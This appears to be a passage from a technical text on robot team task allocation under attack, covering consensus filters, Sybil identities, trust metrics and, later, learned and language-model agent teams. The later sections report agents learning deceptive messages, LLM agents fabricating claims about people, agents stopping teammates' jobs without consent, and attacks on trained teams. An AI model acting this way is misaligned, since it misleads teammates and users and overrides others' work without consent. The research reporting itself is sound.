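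Checking this property takes impractically long for large networks, so Lee and Panagou proved that a simpler condition is enough. In a team of n robots, each honest robot needs at least F + n/2 neighbours, with n/2 rounded down. The five robots above need three neighbours each and have four. To withstand three attackers, a team of 20 needs 13 neighbours per robot, which is a lot for robots spread through a building. The proof assumes that attackers send the same value to all their neighbours, which is why W-MSR can in principle tolerate almost half the team, while the limit for Byzantine agents is a third.

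In a sparse network, the filter can prevent agreement even without an attack. On the line of three robots with F = 1, R1's only neighbour is R2, so R1 discards R2's value whenever their values differ and never changes its own.

*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) adds two practical objections. First, the team has to choose F before it knows how many attackers there are, and it loses its protection if it guesses too low. Second, the team won't respond to a change until at least F + 1 honest robots have observed it independently. If only one robot sees the fire spreading, the others will discard its report as an extreme value.

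### Why the filter doesn't work on bids

W-MSR can remove the honest winning bid from a CBAA auction, because it discards the highest values a robot receives. Suppose R2 has bid 8 for room A and receives R1's bid of 10. With F = 1, R2 discards the 10 and keeps its claim, as it would if its link to R1 had been cut, and the team's total is again 16.

This result is derived from the two rules, not from an experiment, but Wardega and colleagues state that W-MSR works only for methods based on linear averaging. Averaging wouldn't help here, because the mean of the three scores for room A, 7.3, doesn't show which agent should go there.

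More witnesses don't solve the problem either. Several robots can independently measure the same fire, but R1's score comes only from R1, and the others can only repeat it. R2 could accept a bid only after receiving it from F + 1 neighbours. That would protect the bid from tampering by F relays, but every copy would still come from R1. The filter could help if teammates can estimate a bid themselves. If R3 bids 11 for room A, but R1 and R2 both estimate from R3's position that the room is worth about 4 to it, the median is about 4. This depends on knowing R3's true position.

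### Filtering prices

Wang, Ling and Tian (2023), in *Dual-domain Defenses for Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Resource Allocation*, avoid the conflict for resources that can be divided, such as electrical power. In their method, agents filter outliers from prices rather than from allocations, because honest agents should agree on the resource's price but are supposed to end up with different amounts.

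Each agent works out how much it wants at its current price, adjusts the price according to supply and demand, and exchanges prices with its neighbours. In the unprotected version, it then averages these prices. Wang, Ling and Tian give an example in which each agent should receive 50 units, but one attacker can push a neighbour's share to 0 or 100 by sending a suitable false price. Their version replaces the simple average with one of several filters, such as one that discards the highest and lowest prices before averaging.

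Honest agents then provably agree on a price, and their allocation ends up near the best one. How near depends on how well the filter approximates an average over only the honest neighbours. Some error may therefore remain permanently even in a perfect run, and the proof holds only if the filter's own error is fairly small.

In simulations, 100 agents with 15 neighbours each shared 5,000 units while six of them attacked. The unprotected method failed under all four kinds of attack, while the filtered versions stayed close to the optimum. Performance was steady with four to eight attackers. A second test used a standard model of a power grid with 54 generators, one of them malicious. Of the filtering work discussed here, this study comes closest to task allocation, but it allocates power, which can be divided in ways that a room can't.

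With divisible resources, a small error in the price causes a small error in the allocation. The running example suggests that with whole tasks, such an error may have no effect or may send two robots to the same room. If B and C are free, any price between 1 and 4 for room A leads to the best allocation, because R1 prefers A as long as it costs less than 4, and R2 prefers B once A costs more than 1. But if the remaining error left the price at 0.9, R2 would choose A as well, and the total would drop from 23 to 16.

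### Blocking accused robots

Wardega and colleagues' own method doesn't depend on averaging, so it could in principle protect an auction. When an honest robot catches a teammate misbehaving, it sends out a signed accusation, which the others forward until every robot has it. If honest robots never make false accusations, at least one of the two robots in any accusation is an attacker. Each robot looks for the largest set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and ignores information from both robots in each pair. The team therefore loses at most one honest robot's information for every attacker it blocks.

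In an example from Wardega and colleagues, two of seven robots report false sightings of a target. Some honest robots go to those places, find nothing, and accuse the robots that sent them. The team then blocks both attackers and two honest robots, and trusts the other three. The method can catch every attacker only if each one can be paired with a different honest accuser. The network needs only F + 1 separate routes between robots, compared with the 2F + 1 they give for W-MSR, and one honest observer is enough to spread new information. They simulated the method with up to hundreds of robots on target tracking, clock synchronization and working out positions, but not on task allocation.

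Losing honest robots' information would matter more in an auction. If R1 accuses R3, R2 blocks both of them. R2 then ignores R1's honest bid of 10 and drives to room A itself, unless blocked robots must plan around the robots the team still trusts. It is also harder to accuse correctly, because an empty spot where a robot reported a target is good evidence of a lie, but an unsearched room may only mean that the door was stuck.

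### One attacker with many names

All these limits are based on the number of identities, which a Sybil attacker can increase. In the five-robot example, suppose the attacker adds two fake robots that also send 100. With F = 1, the robot whose estimate is 20 discards one of the three false values and averages the remaining values, which moves its estimate to about 49. Raising F to 3 would stop this attack, but not an attack that used a few more fake identities.

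Wardega and colleagues avoid the problem by having a central authority issue every robot's identity before the mission. This is reasonable for a closed team with one owner, but it doesn't suit a team that lets robots from other owners join during the mission.

False identities also undermine payments. The VCG mechanism, which charges each robot for the loss it causes the others, makes honest bidding the best strategy only if each robot bids under one identity. Suppose robot Q would gain 10 from two delivery jobs together and nothing from either alone, while robot P would gain 8 from the pair. With honest bids, Q wins. But if P enters as two robots that each bid 9 for one job, their combined 18 beats Q's 10. Each false robot pays only 1, because the other bidders' total gain, according to their bids, would be 10 without it and is 9 with it. P gets both jobs for 2, and the robots' actual total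 gain falls from 10 to 8.

Gafni and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies*, note that such attacks are risky for a bidder that doesn't know the other bids. If a third robot had bid 8 for each job, P would have paid 16 for work worth 8 to it. They prove that a version of VCG with bids in fixed steps still reaches the best total if all bidders are cautious, meaning that they compare two ways of bidding only in the situations where the results differ, and choose the one with the better worst case. The theorem applies directly to allocation, including tasks that are worth more together than separately, but it doesn't cover a saboteur, who isn't worried about paying too much.

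### Checking where a signal comes from

Robots that communicate by radio can examine the signal as well as the message. Yemini and colleagues describe an earlier method by Gil and colleagues, in which a receiver uses the way a transmission arrives over different paths to build a profile of signal strength in each direction. Messages from one transmitter have very similar profiles, even if they carry different names. The receiver compares the profiles to calculate a trust value between 0 and 1, which tends to be low for an invented robot and high for a real one. Gil and colleagues supported this with theory and experiments.

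The same measurement can expose false positions, such as the one R3 would have to report to make its bid of 11 for room A look honest. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* (Aydın, Akgün and colleagues, 2024) explains that a receiver can compare the direction a signal comes from with the position the sender reports. If R3 reports that it is beside room A but its signal comes from the direction of room C, the reported position is false.

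However, a robot directly behind another has the same bearing from the receiver's position, so this check works poorly in a corridor unless several receivers at different angles can compare their readings. An attacker could also put real transmitters in several places, each with its own profile. The check also applies only to the last sender, so if R2 forwards a bid from R1, R3 would be checking R2. The hijacked R2 at the start of this section would pass every radio test, because it is one real robot in the place it claims to be.

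### Waiting for better evidence

A single radio reading is unreliable, so robots add up their evidence. Yemini and colleagues have robot i keep a running total for each neighbour j:

βᵢⱼ(t) = Σₛ (αᵢⱼ(s) − ½), summed over messages s = 0 to t

where αᵢⱼ(s) is the trust value of one message. Robot i trusts j while the total is zero or more. If honest messages score above one half on average and false ones below, the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks exponentially with the number of messages. The robots first collect readings for a while, then begin averaging with the neighbours they trust. Yemini and colleagues proved that honest robots can reach agreement this way even when attackers exceed the classical limit of half the connectivity. A longer wait brings the result closer to the one they would have reached without an attack.

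An attacker can avoid a fixed cut-off by misbehaving only some of the time. If honest messages have an average trust value of 0.65 and false ones 0.3, an attacker that lies in one message out of five averages 0.58, so its total keeps rising and the others keep trusting it. Aydın and colleagues instead compare each neighbour with the most trusted one, and drop it when the gap between their totals exceeds a limit. The limit grows more slowly than the number of messages, so any steady difference per message eventually adds up to more than the limit. With the settings in their simulations, this attacker's average gap would pass the limit after about 13 messages.

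Tests of the method used 10 honest agents and 15 attackers. The agents collected evidence for 60 steps before they began averaging. The honest agents reached agreement in all 100 trials of each set-up. The value they agreed on was furthest from the correct one when attackers constantly sent false values but were detectable in only a fifth of their messages.

The hard part is deciding how long to wait. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, replace the fixed waiting period with a gradual one:

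xᵢ(t + 1) = λₜ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λₜ) × (average of the current values of i and its trusted neighbours)

Here xᵢ(0) is the robot's own starting value, and λₜ shrinks from near 1 towards 0. Early on, the robot mostly keeps to its own value, so trusting the wrong neighbour does little harm. Later it relies more on the others. If λₜ shrinks slowly, the team ends up closer to the right answer but takes longer to agree than if it shrinks quickly.

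Ballotta and colleagues simulated two platoons of five vehicles that had to agree on a common speed while three malicious vehicles interfered. In one test, a fixed wait of 50 steps was slightly too short and left a much larger error than a well-chosen gradual wait. Both this study and the one by Aydın and colleagues drew their trust values from probability distributions instead of real radios, and tested averaging rather than task allocation.

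An auction may leave little time for gathering evidence; the one in the running example takes only two rounds. In the platoon simulation, honest messages had an average trust value of 0.6 and malicious ones about 0.43. With these averages, a robot would need 231 messages to be 99% sure of accepting an honest neighbour and 452 to be 99% sure of rejecting an attacker, according to the formula that bounds the chance of error. Those are worst-case figures, so real robots might need far fewer.

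Waiting to study each other's signals also lowers the robots' score. Every room in the corridor loses a point per minute, so if all three robots stand still for four minutes, their total falls from 23 to 11. That 12-point loss is larger than the 10 points they would have lost to R3's false position. The same wait would be worthwhile against an attacker who bids 100 for every room and leaves the team with nothing.

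### Making lies expensive

A token economy needs no radio measurements. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo published in 2023. The robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and estimate the share of white tiles. As in the landmark-mapping scheme, each report requires a deposit of tokens. Here a robot earns tokens only if its estimate is within 0.10 of the swarm's current average, so a robot that keeps submitting outliers runs out of tokens and can no longer take part.

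Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo designed this for a swarm with fixed membership. Zakir and colleagues simulated it in a swarm of eight robots that others could join, on a floor that was 25% white. When robots that always reported 0% joined a healthy swarm one at a time, every two minutes, the swarm's estimate of the white area stayed accurate. When half of the original robots were attackers, they pulled the average towards zero, and the system then rejected honest estimates of 25% as outliers. Adding more honest robots didn't correct the estimate.

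Robots can also use the published threshold to choose false reports that will be accepted. If the average is 25%, a robot can report 16% and still get paid, then report a little less once the average has moved. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) addresses this tactic in a scheme where robots pool what they have learned. Its method ranks contributions by their distance from the median and pays according to rank, so a false report just inside the threshold earns less than an honest one. The method rewarded honest robots and penalized malicious ones with up to three attackers present.

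Zakir and colleagues replaced the public threshold with a vote. Each robot lists suspects using its own method, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Newcomers must contribute enough valid estimates before they can vote. The swarm admits new robots only as it removes others, which limits how fast a Sybil attacker can add identities. Some experiments, however, added extra robots on a schedule.

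In the harshest experiment, two attackers joined a healthy swarm of 12 after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined for every robot the swarm removed. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates before they could vote, attackers at one point made up 80% of the swarm, but their share fell below a third during the last 15 minutes, when no more arrived. When newcomers needed only one, attackers took over the voting, removed honest robots, and at times made up the whole swarm. Each set-up had ten simulated runs. In single runs with eight real robots, swarm sizes fell in a similar way. The swarms also removed some honest robots by mistake, particularly when attackers stayed close to the average.

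All of these are sensing or learning tasks, in which honest robots should give similar answers, but honest bids can differ widely. If the system paid only for bids within 2 points of the average for room A, R1 would lose its deposit because it is the best robot for the job. Zakir and colleagues suggest that robots could use the same kind of voting to share charging stations or bandwidth, but they expect each resource to need its own way of detecting misuse.

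### Stopping the robot itself

An attacker that has lost its tokens or its vote can still block a doorway. In one patrol experiment that Wardega and colleagues cite, honest robots surrounded and obstructed any teammate that strayed from its route. RoboRebound, another defence for robot teams, puts a small trusted hardware component in each robot, which disables the robot if it stops passing its teammates' audits. This limits how long a hijacked robot can physically interfere.

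Neither method repairs the auction's records. A false bid reaches a neighbour in one round, which may be well before an audit is due. Under CBBA, R3's bids of 100 would keep blocking R1 and R2 after its hardware had shut it down, so the team also has to erase a robot's claims when it stops the robot.

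## Learned allocators and teams of language-model agents

All the allocators described so far follow rules that people wrote, such as keeping the highest bid or releasing every task that follows a lost one. A learned allocator gets its rule from training, or from a language model that already follows instructions in plain language. In recent simulations, trained allocators complete more work than the standard auctions, but they also fail in ways that auctions don't, sometimes without an attacker.

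### How an allocator learns

Learned allocators are usually trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The agents attempt a mission many times in simulation, and choices that lead to a high reward become more likely. The reward is a number that the designers calculate from the result, often a single number for the whole team. A neural network called the policy turns an agent's observation into a probability for each possible action. The observation is everything the agent can measure or has received from teammates at that moment, and the action is the task it goes to next.

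Suppose the three robots start with an untrained policy and search the rooms four times, for totals of 23, 20, 16 and 13. In the run worth 16, R1 and R2 both went to A. Each run's advantage is its reward minus the average of the others:

Aₖ = Rₖ − average reward of the other runs

The run worth 23 is 6.7 above the other three, and the run worth 16 is 2.7 below. Training then adjusts θ, the numbers inside the network:

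θ ← θ + η × average over all runs of [Aₖ × ∇ log P(choices in run k)]

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∇ log P is the direction that makes the choices in run k more probable. The choices from the run worth 23 become slightly more likely, and those from the run worth 16 slightly less likely. R3's choice of room C in the run worth 16 was correct, but it also becomes less likely because a single team reward doesn't show whose choice was at fault. Such errors cancel out only over a very large number of runs.

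Training can use information that the robots won't have later. Many methods train a second network, called a critic, which receives the state of the whole team from the simulator and estimates how well the mission will end. The training program evaluates each choice against that estimate. After training, the designers discard the critic, and each robot acts on its own observation.

Robots can also learn what to tell each other. Each robot's policy outputs a list of numbers as a message, which its teammates receive as part of their observations. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, and training adjusts both the messages and the responses to them to increase the reward.

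### One learned allocator against the auctions

The update rule above comes from *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Huang and Shen, 2026), where MDGAM is the policy network. Each task has a location, a time window, a duration and one of two types, and an agent may be equipped for one type or both. Agents must return to base by a deadline. They can communicate directly only within a set range, but agents can relay each other's messages.

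An agent chooses its next task whenever it finishes one. It observes its own position and history, the details of all tasks, and the position, completed tasks and latest message of every teammate it can reach. The program first rules out choices that appear impossible to the agent, such as a task whose time window will have closed before it arrives. The agent then takes the most probable remaining option and stores a new message of 128 numbers for teammates to collect. The reward is the number of tasks the team completed. Training compared four versions of each mission, for example with the map rotated. For 100 tasks and seven agents, training took about a million simulated missions and 27 hours on four graphics cards.

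The table gives the average number of tasks completed over 1,000 test missions at the middle communication range. PI-maxAss is a version of Performance Impact that reschedules tasks to complete more of them.

| | 50 tasks, 4 agents | 100 tasks, 7 agents | 150 tasks, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBBA | 33.7 | 69.9 | 107.8 |
| PI-maxAss | 38.0 | 79.6 | 124.3 |
| MDGAM | 38.8 | 82.9 | 131.7 |

In the largest missions, MDGAM completed 22% more tasks than CBBA but only 6% more than PI-maxAss. The comparison with PI-maxAss is a fairer measure of what learning adds, because CBBA is a weak baseline for this problem. MDGAM also sent fewer messages per mission than PI-maxAss (2,149 versus 5,272). Removing the learned messages reduced the seven-agent team's completed tasks only from 82.9 to 81.6, since the agents still exchanged positions and lists of completed tasks.

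A second system shows a similar pattern under worse conditions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty*, simulated robot boats working among storms that slowed them down and blocked their messages. With 20 boats and 100 tasks, the learned policy took an average of 94.7 time steps to finish everything and return to base. CBBA took 116.7, and a greedy rule, in which each boat picks the easiest task for itself, took 109.0. Lin and colleagues attribute CBBA's slower result to its repeated rounds of messages, which the storms disrupted. About a third of the policy's lead over CBBA therefore seems to come from avoiding those rounds, which doesn't require learning. The policy trained with at most 30 boats but still came first in tests with 100.

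### What the team gives up

CBBA has a theorem that guarantees a conflict-free allocation under stated conditions, and MDGAM has no equivalent. Two MDGAM agents that are out of contact can choose the same task, and the one that arrives second wastes the trip. CBBA robots can also do this when the network splits, but their designers know which conditions prevent it, while MDGAM's designers have only its average performance over test missions.

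Those averages hold for missions similar to those in training. Wang and colleagues found that changing the number of tasks reduced performance by at most 0.7%, while having four more or four fewer agents than in training reduced it by about 3%. These changes are small, and the simulator did not model lost packets or delays, so the results don't show how MDGAM would perform over a lossy channel.

A single object too heavy for the whole team to move can stop every robot, even without an attacker or lost messages. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-robot Task Allocation for Multi-object Transportation with Infeasible Tasks* (Shida, Jimbo et al., 2025) describes this failure in an earlier learned method, where all the robots attach themselves to the object and stay there.

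For each object, their remedy records how long robots have held it without moving it. The record grows at a rate equal to the tenth power of the share of the team stuck there, so half the team adds about a thousandth as much as the whole team. Each robot learns from this record when to drop an object, and can return to it when more robots join. But a cloud server keeps and broadcasts the record, so the team again depends on one computer.

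Agents that exchange learned messages also lose a simple way to check each other's bids. Teammates can reject a bid of 100 when no room is worth more than 12, but they have no such limit to apply to a message of 128 numbers whose meaning nobody defined. Silence also becomes harder to interpret when robots learn when to communicate and with whom, as they do in *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026). A quiet teammate may have crashed, or it may have learned that it had nothing useful to send.

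### How an agent learned to mislead its team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) showed in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents can learn to send deceptive messages without being rewarded for deception. They first trained cooperative teams on three grid-world tasks. In two of them, six agents explored a map and earned a reward for each cell no agent had visited before. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without occupying the same cell.

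The researchers then replaced one agent with a selfish one and trained it to maximise its own reward while the other agents' policies stayed fixed. Finally, they trained the cooperative agents again with the selfish agent present. The table gives the average reward per agent.

| | Cooperative agents at first | After one turns selfish | The selfish agent | Cooperative agents after retraining | The selfish agent then |
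|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the whole map | 67.1 | 45.6 | 103.7 | 60.8 | 32.9 |
| Exploring one side | 52.9 | 34.8 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 8.9 | 37.7 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

Most of the harm came through the messages. When the researchers cut off the selfish agent's messages in the first task, its reward was only 45.5 and the others kept 58.6. In a map divided so that the agents had nothing to compete for, the messages made no difference. An agent can therefore become deceptive without a hostile goal if its reward ignores its teammates, they all want the same resource, and its messages affect their choices.

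To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct a sender's observation from its message. The reconstructions matched what cooperative agents had observed but not what the selfish agent had observed, and the selfish agent's messages misled teammates about which cells the team had covered. Such a decoder makes learned messages partly readable, as bids are. But the selfish agent's teammates could not have checked the decoded messages against its true observation, which the researchers could see only because they ran the simulator.

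Retraining recovered 71% of the cooperative agents' loss in the first task and about 90% in the other two. The two sides trained in turn, so the result doesn't show what happens if the selfish agent learns a new lie after this retraining. Blumenkamp and Prorok left joint training for later work.

### Attacks on trained teams

Later attacks needed less access. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered attackers who can read the agents' observations but not their policies, and attackers who can't read anything. Their method distorts what each agent perceives so that teammates see their surroundings inconsistently and stop working together. It was effective across 22 simulated environments.

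An attacker may be able to harm a whole team by disturbing a single agent. The attack in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) disturbs only one agent, and it lowered the team's reward in every environment tested. One of these was MPE-spread, a small allocation problem in which agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. In some of the competitive games, the team's win rate fell to 0%. The attack also worked well on teams trained against a variety of attackers.

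Retraining has a mixed record as a defence. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports attacks carried out through agents that belong to neither side, in StarCraft II and other settings. Simple retraining did not protect the victims well, even when they trained against the same attack with the right number of attackers. A stronger defence, PATROL, did work, but only in a zero-sum game between one attacker and one victim.

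How well a team resists free-riders seems to depend heavily on the opponent it trained against. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studied teams of six in which some agents take more than their share. It trained cooperative policies, then let a new free-rider learn the best way to exploit them. It measured the free-rider's success by a ratio that falls to 1.0 when free-riding gains nothing. The ratio was 1.8 to 2.2 for teams trained against a fixed opponent, and 1.2 to 1.5 for teams trained against one opponent that kept learning, a group of four or a league.

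When training allowed up to four free-riders, a single free-rider was still the hardest case, at 1.13 to 1.60. Two or more gained almost nothing because they had fewer cooperators to exploit. This result may not apply to sabotage, since saboteurs do not need the team to produce anything worth taking.

### Putting a proof back in

Designers can also write part of the policy by hand, so that a theorem applies to it. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks that need at least k robots at once. Suppose a door takes three robots to lift, and three of a team's five honest robots are ready. An attacker can also send messages. If each robot starts lifting once it counts four offers, the attacker can send an offer to only one of the ready robots. That robot counts four and lifts alone, while the other two count three and give up. Raising the threshold to five doesn't prevent this,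 because the same attack works when four robots are ready.

Mao and colleagues use several rounds and keep secret which one is last. In every round before the final decision, a robot stays in only if it counts at least k + t offers, where t is the number of attackers. Here that means four offers, while the final decision requires only three. If the attacker splits the group, the two robots left can count at most three offers in the next round, and both drop out. The attacker can make the lift fail only by splitting the group just before the final decision. If the number of rounds is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, the chance of this is at most 1 in 10, similar to the limit for two robots that want to swap rooms over a jammed channel.

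In the full system, each robot's learned policy decides when to offer help, and the fixed protocol decides whether the robots go ahead. The theorem covers only the protocol's decision. A badly trained policy can still make robots offer to lift the wrong door, but an attacker who sends false messages can rarely leave one robot lifting it alone.

### Language-model teams under attack

Language-model agents can divide work without being trained to do so. Each agent receives a role and a goal in words, and the team assigns tasks through conversation or a manager. A bid may then be a sentence, such as "I'm next to room A and my battery is full." People can read such a bid more easily than 128 unexplained numbers, but it has no fixed format, so a simple cap or a comparison of lists no longer works as a check.

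Attackers inside such teams do more harm when they work together. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026), teams completed 35.67% of their tasks on average when attackers acted independently and 30.33% when attackers adapted their strategies to each other. A defence that corrects messages sentence by sentence recovered part of the loss. The tests include exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, so they measure how well false information spreads through a team rather than how well the team allocates tasks. The earlier example of drone teams that mistook disguised intruders for birds is closer to task allocation.

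Markets give agents a further reason to mislead each other, since every agent works for a different owner. The learned bidders that kept prices low without any agreement are one example. Agents can also fabricate claims without being asked to. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had personal-assistant agents arrange group meals and trips. In more than half of the runs with Anthropic's Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. A market that accepted such claims as bids would receive false bids even if every owner were honest, though the study did not test a market.

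### When safety is nobody's task

Teams of cooperative agents can neglect something important even when every task has been assigned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of Claude agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The researchers compared the result with that of a single agent using the same model.

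The task was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, and no program could do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams sacrificed safety more often.

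The size of the gap depended on both the model and the task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model working alone, or even from tests of the team on another task.

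Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the gap by 84%, to 4 points. For the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

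In the running example, this is like R1 driving past room B, seeing that nobody has searched it, and continuing to A because B belongs to R2. R1 has followed its instructions. Training agents to ignore these boundaries would be risky, because an agent that abandoned its own task whenever it saw a problem elsewhere could also do harm.

Several natural remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Having a lead made testing and repair more common. The specification barely affected either, and seems to have worked by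 making the agents more cautious within their own modules. Both measures add some central authority, which a team of robots may not have when its communication links fail.

### When each agent serves a different user

The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* shared a goal. Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent its own user and had all the users draw on one limited resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. In one setting, researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models. In another, programmers competed to get fixes into a software release. In the third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, for teams whose agents could message each other.

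| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

With the shared budget, the share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank a teammate's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The group usually scored higher when this happened, so a measure of total value would have rewarded it.

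Unlike auctions, these teams had no common scale for comparing tasks. Each user described the importance of a job in words to one agent, and only the coordinator could read all the descriptions together. In the software release, the team of Opus 5 agents often merged fixes in an order that had little to do with their value. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's priorities, the team did about as well as one with a leader, and better than the coordinator, without needing a central planner.

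In the clinic, by contrast, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%.

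In the personal-assistant tests, messages arrived, but agents often acted before reading them. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order or booking had been sent this request in 94–99% of completed cases but had read it in only 47–67%. For a robot team, an unread message would have the same effect as a lost bid. When failed Opus 5 runs were simply retried, 46% succeeded. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout raised this only to 47%, while blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73%.

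### Identical agents make identical choices

Agents can also waste capacity when they all have the right information and act on it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), language-model agents in groups of 16 each had one job to send to either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one test, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A. The ten that A turned away then all moved to B, and the eight that B turned away all went back to A. The jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see the counts.

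In another test, A had broken down and recovered, and the agents received a record showing that it worked again. Nine jobs remained, with one round left. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

In all 24 groups of nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent chose A when it knew that a recovery would last. Each group completed six jobs and left B idle, whereas seven agents at A and two at B would have completed eight. An agent that chose B would have been certain to succeed, while each agent at A had a two-in-three chance. But the agents had identical prompts that didn't indicate which of them should switch.

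Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number, with no instruction on how to use it. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more over the two servers and completed more jobs when the members of a group had different numbers than when they shared the same one. They chose each server about as often in both cases, but with different numbers they no longer all chose the same one at once. CBAA similarly uses robot numbers to break ties. If R1 and R2 had equal scores for every room, they could end up in different rooms only because their numbers differ.

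## Group outcomes that no robot was programmed to produce

The nine agents that all sent their jobs to server A had followed their instructions, so there was no faulty agent to repair. Engineers call such a failure emergent because it comes from the way the agents interact. A test in three steps separates emergent failures from ordinary faults:

1. Write down what each robot's own specification requires.
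2. Check each robot's log against that specification.
3. Check whether the group met the swarm-level property, meaning a requirement on the whole group, such as "every room gets searched".

A group failure is emergent if every robot followed its rules. When a broken link led R1 and R2 to search room A twice, the failure was emergent because each had bid as its rules required for the messages it had. R3's false bid of 11 for room A was not an emergent failure, because R3 broke the rule that a robot bids its true score.

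Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested five real robots in a mock cloakroom 3.7 metres square. The robots wandered at random and carried the platforms that hold people's coats to one wall. One safety requirement was that no robot should ever enter the area in front of the fire exit. In five 200-second trials, a robot was in that area for an average of 73 seconds per trial. The robots' random walk did not account for the exit.

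One objection is that this only gives a new name to an incomplete specification, and for the requirement to keep the exit clear, the objection is right. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a radio beacon at the exit and having each robot avoid it. Once every robot's specification includes that rule, a robot in front of the exit violates its own specification.

It doesn't work as well for the second requirement, that at most one robot may be in the buffer zone around the exit area, because whether a path is acceptable depends on where the other robots are. A rule such as "stay out if another robot is inside" fails when two robots each see an empty zone and enter from opposite sides at the same moment. A rule of "never enter" would prevent this, but it would also keep out a single robot, which the requirement allows in.

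That solution doesn't work when the requirement is that at least one robot does a task. A rule for R1 alone can ensure that some robot searches room B only if it makes R1 always search B itself. A designer could assign B to R2 in advance, but that is a central plan, and it fails if R2 crashes.

Other requirements count events across the group. In an example from *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), robots must come within two metres of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds, counted across the whole swarm. If ten robots each do so once in that time, the swarm breaks the rule even though no single robot has done anything wrong. The robot safety standards that the paper reviews cover individual machines and omit such swarm-level properties.

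### Response thresholds

Ants and bees divide work without bids or shared records, and some robot teams copy their method. Each task gives off a signal of how badly it needs doing, such as the temperature of a nest. In a model by Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg, which *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* describes, each worker has a threshold for each task and usually starts work once the signal exceeds it. The usual formula for the probability that a robot takes up a task is

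P = s² / (s² + θ²)

where s is the need the robot senses and θ is its threshold. When s equals θ, the probability is one half. Work reduces the need, and a neglected task becomes more urgent until someone does it.

Suppose ten identical robots sense a need equal to their threshold, and the task takes two of them. On average, five respond at once. The chance that exactly two respond is 4%, and the chance that more than two respond is 95%. If the need were half the threshold, P would be 0.2 and the group would send two robots on average.

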